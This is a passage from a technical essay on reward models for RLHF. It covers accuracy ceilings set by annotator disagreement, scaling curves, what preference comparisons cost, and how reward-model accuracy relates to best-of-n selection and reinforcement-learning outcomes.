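and neither factor on the right is ever negative. The two are equal only if every comparison is either unanimous or an even split.

For the upper limit, c² + (1 − c)² can be rewritten as (1 + (2c − 1)²)/2, so 2a − 1 is the average of (2c − 1)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so 2a − 1 ≥ (2C − 1)². Solving for C gives

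a ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

For a given rate of agreement, the accuracy ceiling is highest if annotators split in the same proportion on every comparison. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 72.6% and 83.6%. It would be 72.6% if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if they split 83.6 to 16.4 on every comparison.

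| Who judged the same comparisons | Agreement (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization labelers, training comparisons | 72 | 72 to 83.2 |
| Summarization labelers, news articles | 66.9 | 66.9 to 79.1 |
| Summarization researchers | 73 | 73 to 83.9 |
| Summarization labelers and researchers | 77 | At least 77 |
| InstructGPT training labelers | 72.6 | 72.6 to 83.6 |
| InstructGPT held-out labelers | 77.3 | 77.3 to 86.9 |
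| Anthropic crowdworkers and researchers | 63 | At least 63 |

The upper limit assumes both people come from the same population, so it doesn't apply to the rows that mix two groups. If Anthropic's crowdworkers all used one standard and its researchers all used another, the groups could disagree on 37% of comparisons while a model predicted the crowdworkers' choices perfectly. The lower limit still holds, because a researcher's choice is one possible prediction of a crowdworker's.

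These limits also apply to a model that doesn't know who the labeler is. A model that knew each person's tastes could do better, but if the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is typical, its ceiling for predicting one person's choices is still between 68% and 80%.

### Where in the range the ceiling lies

Stiennon and colleagues had several labelers judge some of the pairs of summaries from their early model. Two labelers agreed 68.6% of the time, which puts the accuracy ceiling between 68.6% and 80.5%. Pairs of labels can't narrow that range any further, but larger panels can. The majority of a panel of at least three labelers matched another labeler's choice 74.4% of the time. Because the majority serves as a prediction of that choice, the ceiling must be at least about 74.4%, with a standard error of 2 points.

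OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeler 70.8% of the time on these summaries, about as often as other labelers did. A small panel of labelers did almost 4 points better, so disagreement between labelers was probably not what limited the model's accuracy.

The size of the panel's advantage also indicates how disagreement was spread across comparisons. If every comparison had been unanimous or evenly split, a majority of three would have predicted the next labeler's choice no better than one labeler. If labelers had instead split about 80 to 20 on every comparison, a majority of three would have predicted that choice 74.4% of the time, the observed figure. The match is partly luck, given the standard error and the varying size of the panels, but it suggests a ceiling closer to 80% than to 69%.

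Anthropic's comparisons seem to be more uneven. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on them and sorted held-out comparisons by how much higher the models scored the response the human had chosen. Where the models scored both responses almost equally, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 54.4% of the time, so many of these comparisons may be close to even splits. In the 500 comparisons where the rejected response outscored the chosen one by the most, GPT-4 agreed with the human label 16.4% of the time. Many of those labels look like mistakes on fairly clear comparisons, although GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases. With this mixture of close calls and mistakes, the accuracy ceiling would be below its upper limit, but more careful labeling could raise it.

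### The claim of a 60% to 70% ceiling

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, states that the test sets from Anthropic's assistant and OpenAI's summarization project have accuracy ceilings between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree. It cites Wang and colleagues, who instead report that annotators agree with each other about 60% to 70% of the time. That range comes from Anthropic's 63%, which measures agreement between two groups, and InstructGPT's 72.6%, which is not about the summarization data.

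The benchmark's own results contradict the claim. An appendix by Lambert and colleagues lists one reward model with 75.7% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness test and another with 76.7% on OpenAI's summaries. These tests contain about 6,200 and 9,000 comparisons, so sampling error can't explain scores that far above 70%. Unless the test labels had leaked into the training data, the ceilings must be at least about as high as these scores. The Google model's 79.3% accuracy on held-out summary comparisons is also evidence against the claim.

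This mistake can lead a developer to misread a data curve. If they believe the ceiling is 70%, they would think a reward model at 69% accuracy has only one point left to gain. If the ceiling is 80%, the model can still gain 11 points, which would take ten doublings of the comparison data at 1.1 points per doubling.

### Estimates from many labels per comparison

With enough labels on every comparison, researchers can estimate the ceiling without training a model. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) shows that the lowest possible error is the average share of people on the less popular side.

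*Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, reports that few preference datasets have several individual labels per comparison. In PRISM, a large collection of conversations with chatbots, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people judged the same responses.

Small panels also make the ceiling look too high, because chance produces a majority even where people are evenly split. If three people choose by tossing coins, the average share on the majority side is 75%. With five people it is 69%, and with 15 it is 60%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) proves that this bias can shrink much faster as the number of labels grows than earlier theory suggested, depending on how well separated the two classes are.

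This bias affects recent estimates for other kinds of preferences. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair. One of the ceilings it reports, 74.1%, is the average share of raters on the majority side. That is only about 5 points higher than if the raters had chosen at random. The real ceiling for predicting one designer's choice must be below 74.1%.

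*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, shows how much the accuracy ceiling can rise when it is calculated only on pairs with a clear majority. On such pairs, the study's ceilings fall from 88.7% to 83.6% and 76.4% as the recordings get cleaner, much as labelers found it harder to choose between the responses of better chat models. But when the researchers split the 15 listeners for the cleanest recordings into random halves, the two halves chose the same winner only 53% of the time. A ceiling of 76.4% on the selected pairs is therefore compatible with almost random choices overall.

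Splitting the annotators can also correct the bias. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) uses half of each item's annotators to find the best prediction and the other half to test it, so chance majorities in one half don't count as real agreement. Under this method, a model score clearly above the resulting ceiling counts as a sign of an error, such as leaked test labels, and not of superhuman performance.

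Another approach assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, uses this assumption to calculate a ceiling of 83.9% from a 71.7% agreement rate. With two options, the same assumption gives the upper limit derived above, so it is the most optimistic choice. The assumption can be checked in TripScore because annotators had three options. It predicts that all three annotators would agree 59.2% of the time, and they agreed 59.0% of the time. With two options, the pairwise agreement rate already determines how often three people agree, so the same check would need at least four labels per comparison.

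### What a short curve can hide

Without such labels, a developer might hope to find the ceiling by watching the data curve bend toward it. But a curve that is heading for a ceiling can look straight over a short range, as the power law in the earlier examples does. Suppose a reward model has 63% accuracy with 8,000 comparisons and can never exceed 75%, so it starts 12 points below its limit. If each doubling of the data removes 10.5% of the remaining gap, then after k doublings

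accuracy = 75 − 12 × 0.895^k

Over the first three doublings, this curve rises almost exactly as much as a log-linear one with the summarization study's 1.1 points per doubling:

| Comparisons | Curve with a 75% limit (%) | Log-linear curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| 64,000 | 66.4 | 66.3 |
| 512,000 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| 4.1 million | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| 33 million | 71.8 | 76.2 |

At 512,000 comparisons, eight times the size of OpenAI's summarization dataset, the two curves differ by only 0.8 points. They separate clearly only after several million comparisons, more than Meta collected for Llama 2.

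Detecting the bend earlier would take a very precise experiment. The curve with a limit gains 3.4 points from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and 2.4 points from 64,000 to 512,000, so the researchers would have to detect a difference of about 1 point between the two gains. If one gain has a standard error of 1.5 points on 1,000 test comparisons, as in the earlier example, they would need roughly 28,000 test comparisons. That estimate ignores variation between training runs. If repeated runs differ by half a point, a typical amount in the Google experiment with 25 random seeds, then with one run at each size the difference between the gains has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is larger than the difference.

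Telling one ceiling from another is harder still. Like the curve with a limit of 75%, a curve with a limit of 84% can start at 63% and gain 3.4 points by 64,000 comparisons, if each doubling of the data closes 5.7% of the remaining gap to the limit. At 512,000 comparisons it reaches 69.2%, less than half a point above the 75% curve. Accuracy measurements over the range most studies cover are therefore compatible with almost any ceiling that the agreement rates allow.

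A plateau in accuracy wouldn't show that a reward model has reached the limit set by annotator disagreement, because a small model can run out of capacity well below that limit. The developer can check by training a larger model on the same comparisons. If the larger model scores higher on the same test, the smaller one hadn't reached the limit. Larger models scored higher in OpenAI's summarization experiment.

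A well-calibrated model may still be below the accuracy ceiling. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness model was well calibrated, so when it gave a response a 70% chance of winning, people chose that response about 70% of the time. This could happen because people split 70 to 30 on each of those comparisons, or because they were unanimous on all of them and the model could identify the winner only 70% of the time. In the second case, a better model could still gain 30 percentage points of accuracy on those comparisons.

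### How majority votes raise the measurable ceiling

A developer can raise the ceiling of a test by collecting several labels for each test comparison and using the majority. The reward model is unchanged, but fewer of its correct predictions count as errors. In the table, people split 80 to 20 on every comparison, and the reward model picks the more popular response 90% of the time:

| Labels per test comparison | Ceiling (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Measured gain when the model picks the popular response 1 point more often |
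|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 89.6 | 81.7 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 85.4 | 0.88 |

Testing against majority votes instead of single labels makes a data curve steeper. A gain of 1.1 points per doubling on single labels would appear as about 1.5 points on a test that uses the majority of three labels per comparison. Gains per doubling are comparable between studies only if the test labels are similarly reliable.

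In practice, comparing a reward model with a panel's majority vote instead of a single labeler can raise its measured accuracy only slightly. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched single labelers 70.8% of the time and panels 72.5%, with a standard error of almost 4 points for the panels. A majority vote would have made little difference if people were evenly divided on many of the comparisons, because the result on those would be random however many people voted.

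Some developers go further and keep only the clearest comparisons. *RMB* (2024), another reward-model benchmark, reports 70% agreement between annotators on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. The paper also tests AI judges on a separate set of comparisons that all three annotators had agreed on, and the best method matched the annotators 84.7% of the time on helpfulness and 97.6% on harmlessness. These scores exceed the agreement rates partly because the selection removed the hard comparisons. RewardBench avoids most of the problem by using pairs in which one response is better for a reason people can verify, such as a bug in the other. The best model in the original paper scored 97.3% on the benchmark's reasoning section.

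With a fixed number of labels, however, labeling more comparisons once each is better for detecting a small improvement, as it is for training. Three labels on each of 1,000 comparisons make a given improvement look about 30% larger than single labels do, but single labels on 3,000 comparisons reduce the standard error by 42% from its value with 1,000. Repeated labels are more useful for finding out how far a reward model is from the ceiling.

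## What the next point of accuracy costs and what it is worth

More comparisons can improve a reward model that is still below its accuracy ceiling. At plausible prices, one more point of accuracy would have cost the early developers between about $10,000 and $1.7 million. How much that point is worth depends on how they use the reward model. Accuracy is a fairly good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but a much weaker guide to how good a policy it will produce through reinforcement learning.

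### The price of a comparison

Developers rarely publish what they pay per comparison, so outsiders have to piece the price together from contracts, working times and estimates.

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract with a labeling company at about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Lambert gives no price per comparison, but warns that buyers often throw out much of the early data because of quality problems and probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a final model. If a buyer discards a fifth of the comparisons, each remaining one effectively costs 25% more.

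Working time gives another estimate of the cost. A WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the 16,000 used for training required roughly 2,700 hours. Nakano and colleagues paid their contractors by the hour but don't give the rate. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a wage of £9 (about $12) an hour for a much simpler task, labeling TikTok comments for hate speech. That came to 8.3 cents per comment, or about 25 seconds of work. At the same wage, a WebGPT comparison would cost $2. Most of WebGPT's contractors had at least an undergraduate degree, so they may well have earned more, and at $30 an hour a comparison would cost $5.

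Other estimates fall on both sides of these figures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, based on an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful responses. That figure covers only the workers' pay, and a conversation is not quite the same as a comparison.

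The highest estimates are for Llama 2. Lambert's July 2023 post *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* estimates in one passage that Meta spent about $25 million on comparisons, or about $18 each, and in another that it spent more than $8 million, or about $6 each. The $6 figure is the better estimate because Lambert corrected the second passage after noticing that he had originally counted prompts instead of comparisons. Both figures assume that Meta paid roughly the market rate, which it has not confirmed.

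The calculations below use $1.30 as a low price and $6 as a high one.

### What the next point costs

The table applies the earlier formula for the next point, D(2^(1/g) − 1), to the slopes that OpenAI and Anthropic measured, with D for the comparisons already collected and g for the gain per doubling:

| Experiment | Comparisons already collected | Gain per doubling (points) | Extra comparisons for one more point | Cost at $1.30 each | Cost at $6 each | Cost of each further point, relative to the one before |
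|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization | 64,000 | 1.1 | 56,000 | $73,000 | $337,000 | 1.9 times |
| WebGPT | 16,000 | 1.8 | 7,500 | $10,000 | $45,000 | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, natural logarithm | 80,000 | 1.04 | 76,000 | $99,000 | $455,000 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic, base 10 | 80,000 | 0.45 | 291,000 | $379,000 | $1.7 million | 4.6 times |

These costs are calculations from reported slopes, not figures reported by any developer. The low price is also unrealistic for WebGPT, since $1.30 for 10 minutes of work is less than $8 an hour.

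The last column is 2^(1/g), the factor by which the dataset must grow to gain each point. For the summarization experiment at the high price, the first extra point costs $337,000 and the fifth costs $4.2 million. All five would take 1.4 million comparisons, about as many as Meta collected for Llama 2.

The number of comparisons needed for each point grows even faster if the curve bends. With the power law from the earlier examples, the next point after Anthropic's 80,000 comparisons would take about 93,000 more instead of 76,000. The point after that would take 258,000 instead of 148,000.

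At $6 each, a typical $500,000 contract buys about 83,000 comparisons. By the same arithmetic, adding them to the 64,000 in the summarization experiment would raise accuracy by about 1.3 points, or 1.1 points if the developer had to discard a fifth of them. Meta's last weekly batch for Llama 2 would have cost around $1.4 million at Lambert's corrected estimate, for a gain of only about 0.3 points based on the number of comparisons alone.

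### What else the money could buy

A larger reward model is often the cheapest alternative. According to Banerjee and colleagues, running an open model in July 2026 cost $0.05 per million input tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters and $0.29 for one with 32 billion. If each response and its prompt together take 400 tokens, scoring a million responses would cost about $20 with the smaller model and $116 with the larger one. Training takes about three times as much computing per token as scoring, so training the larger model once on 64,000 comparisons would cost about $45.

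Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is two doublings, would add 3.6 points at the rate in OpenAI's summarization experiment, and 0.8 to 1 point at the rates for WebGPT and Anthropic (with natural logarithms). Even the smallest of these gains costs far less to get from a larger model than from more comparisons, as long as the developer doesn't have to train that model from scratch. However, the gains may shrink at larger sizes, and a developer that already uses the largest model it can run can't get them this way.

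The choice of starting model can matter as much as its size. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged mathematics better than those built on Llama models with 70 billion. Training twice on the same comparisons, which developers usually avoid, sometimes helped too. Eight of the 18 best combinations of starting model and data used two passes. Trying these options requires some computing but no new labels.

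Paying for several labels per comparison usually improves accuracy less than spending the same money on new comparisons. Suppose a developer has 64,000 comparisons with one label each, a random 20% of the labels are wrong, and each doubling of the data adds 1.1 points of accuracy. Another 128,000 labels would cost $166,000 at the low price. If the developer uses them to label every existing comparison twice more and takes the majority, the dataset becomes worth about 111,000 single-label comparisons, and accuracy rises by 0.9 points. If the developer labels new comparisons instead, the dataset grows to 192,000 comparisons, and accuracy rises by 1.7 points.

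Experts are worth a higher price if they make far fewer mistakes. By the earlier calculation for random errors, a developer should pay an expert who is wrong 10% of the time up to 1.8 times as much per label as someone who is wrong 20% of the time, and up to 4 times as much as someone who is wrong 30% of the time. An expert's label could be worth far more than this when ordinary labelers tend to make the same mistake, such as preferring a confident answer with a subtle error in it, because more labels from them would only teach the reward model to make that mistake more consistently.

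### Labels from language models

Labels from language models are cheaper than any of these. Banerjee and colleagues produced complete comparisons, including the prompts and both responses, for 1.0 cent each on general requests and 1.9 cents on summaries. Nearly all the money went on judging, because a language model voted 32 times on every pair. A single vote cost about 0.03 cents, around 4,000 times less than the $1.30 they assume for a person.

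They then tested how much improvement a fixed budget buys. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with direct preference optimization. Another language model compared the trained models' responses with reference responses. On general requests, most of the improvement from machine-made data came within the first few hundred dollars. For $1,000, they could buy only 769 human comparisons, which barely helped. With 10,000 human comparisons from HelpSteer3, at an assumed cost of $13,000, two of the three models beat the best result from machine-made data.

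On summaries, human comparisons never matched machine-made data. The Qwen model's responses beat the references 41% of the time before training, but only 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. It needed about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to return to its original win rate. Splitting $13,000 between human and machine-made data didn't help either. The Llama model won 52% to 56% of the time when trained on the mixtures, compared with 59% on human data alone and 72% on the best machine-made dataset.

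This experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of machine labels for training reward models. The two kinds of data differed in their responses as well as their labels, and OpenAI's summaries came from much older models. Since each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses, better-written responses would have helped it even if the labels had been no better. A fairer test would have people and language models label the same pairs, then compare the accuracy of the resulting reward models.

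The machine-made data also stopped helping early. One model's win rate on general requests fell from 88% to 79% when the budget for machine-made data reached $1,000. The researchers suggest that the data eventually adds little new information because one small model writes all the responses and one model judges them. Although 56,000 machine-made comparisons cost $1,100, a developer can't count on them to add a point of accuracy.

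A small budget for human labels may go further if people check machine labels instead of labeling the whole dataset. At Skywork's prices, the roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human annotations behind its 26 million filtered pairs would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

### What a point buys when picking the best response

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several responses and keep the one with the highest score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* analyzes a case that makes it possible to calculate the value of accuracy for this purpose. The reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. If ρ is the correlation between scores and true rewards, a standard formula gives

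accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which can be rearranged to

ρ = sin(π(accuracy − 1/2))

A response that scores two standard deviations above average has, on average, a true reward 2ρ standard deviations above average. With a perfect reward model, it would be two. The reward model therefore achieves a share ρ of the improvement that a perfect one would, however many responses it chooses from:

| Accuracy (%) | Share of the best possible improvement (%) | Further improvement from one more point of accuracy (%) |
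|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 | 9.6 |
| 70 | 59 | 4.3 |
| 80 | 81 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 95 | 1.0 |

Each point of accuracy costs more than the one before and is worth less. However, the table measures accuracy against the true ranking. Human labels contain errors, so one point measured against them usually corresponds to more than one point in the table.

Generating more responses can substitute for accuracy. In this model, choosing from 32 responses instead of 16 raises the average improvement by 17%, as much as raising accuracy from 70% to about 74%. On the summarization curve, those 4 points would take more than 12 times as many comparisons. But the developer pays for the extra responses on every request, and with real reward models, choosing from more responses also increases the risk of overoptimization.

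In experiments, more accurate reward models tend to pick better responses. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The correlation is this high partly because the paper tested a wide range of reward models, so it doesn't show that a 1-point difference in score between two good ones would noticeably affect the quality of their choices.

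### Why reinforcement learning weakens the link

Touvron and colleagues at Meta call reward model accuracy "one of the most important proxies for the final performance" of Llama 2-Chat. They argue that, everything else being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Later experiments suggest that this condition often doesn't hold.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested the claim with ten reward models, trained on copies of the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model was used in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies. The test compared a policy trained on the gold model's scores with one trained on a proxy's scores, and measured what share of the first policy's improvement the second achieved. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for picking the best response and 0.61 for reinforcement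 learning. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could still differ considerably. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 for picking the best response but only 0.15 for reinforcement learning.

One reason is that reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences between scores, while accuracy depends only on their order. Training makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If a reward model gives all the policy's likely responses nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

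*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* demonstrates this with a gold reward model and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with all scores adjusted to a common scale:

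| Reward model | Variance of scores on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on other models' responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Compressed gold model | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with its accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

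The negative correlations come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately distorted, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The experiment also favors fast improvement over lasting improvement. With longer training, policies trained on inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. But a developer who measures accuracy only on other models' responses could easily choose the wrong reward model. Of the three trained reward models in the table, the one that scores best on that test is the worst at judging responses from the policy it has to train.

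*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports that some reward model errors can even help training. In one of its simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy is initially much more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one, training first makes the mediocre response dominant and then stalls, because the policy almost never produces anything better to learn from. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy avoids this stall and reaches the best response sooner, even though an accuracy measure would count that score as an error.

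They also trained four language models with each of 13 public reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They tried ignoring ranking mistakes in which the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training rarely makes such responses more likely. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlation never reached 0.4.

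RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and *RewardBench 2* found that accuracy stopped mattering above a certain level. The team trained the same policy with 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine sets of tasks. The policy started at 54.1, and reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to around 60. The policy did much worse when the reward model was built on a different model family, even if the reward model's benchmark score was high.

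However, these experiments mostly compare reward models that differ in many ways. A developer who adds comparisons of the same kind and retrains the same reward model changes much less, so the gain in accuracy is more likely to carry over to the policy. More comparisons did produce better responses in the simulated experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, but the improvement was slow. Under Aouad and colleagues' square-root law, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain in reward by only 2.7% and would cost between $390,000 and $1.8 million at the prices used here.

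### How many comparisons to buy

A developer who can put a dollar value on a point of accuracy can calculate when to stop. On a log-linear curve, the cost of accuracy at any moment is pD·ln 2/g dollars per point, where p is the price of a comparison. This cost rises with D until it equals the value of a point, V, at

D = gV/(p·ln 2)

If a point of accuracy is worth $500,000 and each doubling of the number of comparisons adds 1.1 points, the developer should stop at about 132,000 comparisons at $6 each, or about 610,000 at $1.30 each.

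Estimating V is the difficult part, because it depends on how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy. A developer can estimate this by training policies with reward models built on a quarter, half and all of the existing comparisons, then asking people to compare the policies' responses. A rough estimate is enough to get close to the best accuracy, but mistakes are expensive. If the developer in this example values a point at $500,000 when it is worth $250,000, it buys twice as many comparisons as it should. The extra 66,000 comparisons cost about $400,000 at $6 each and add 1.1 points, worth $275,000.
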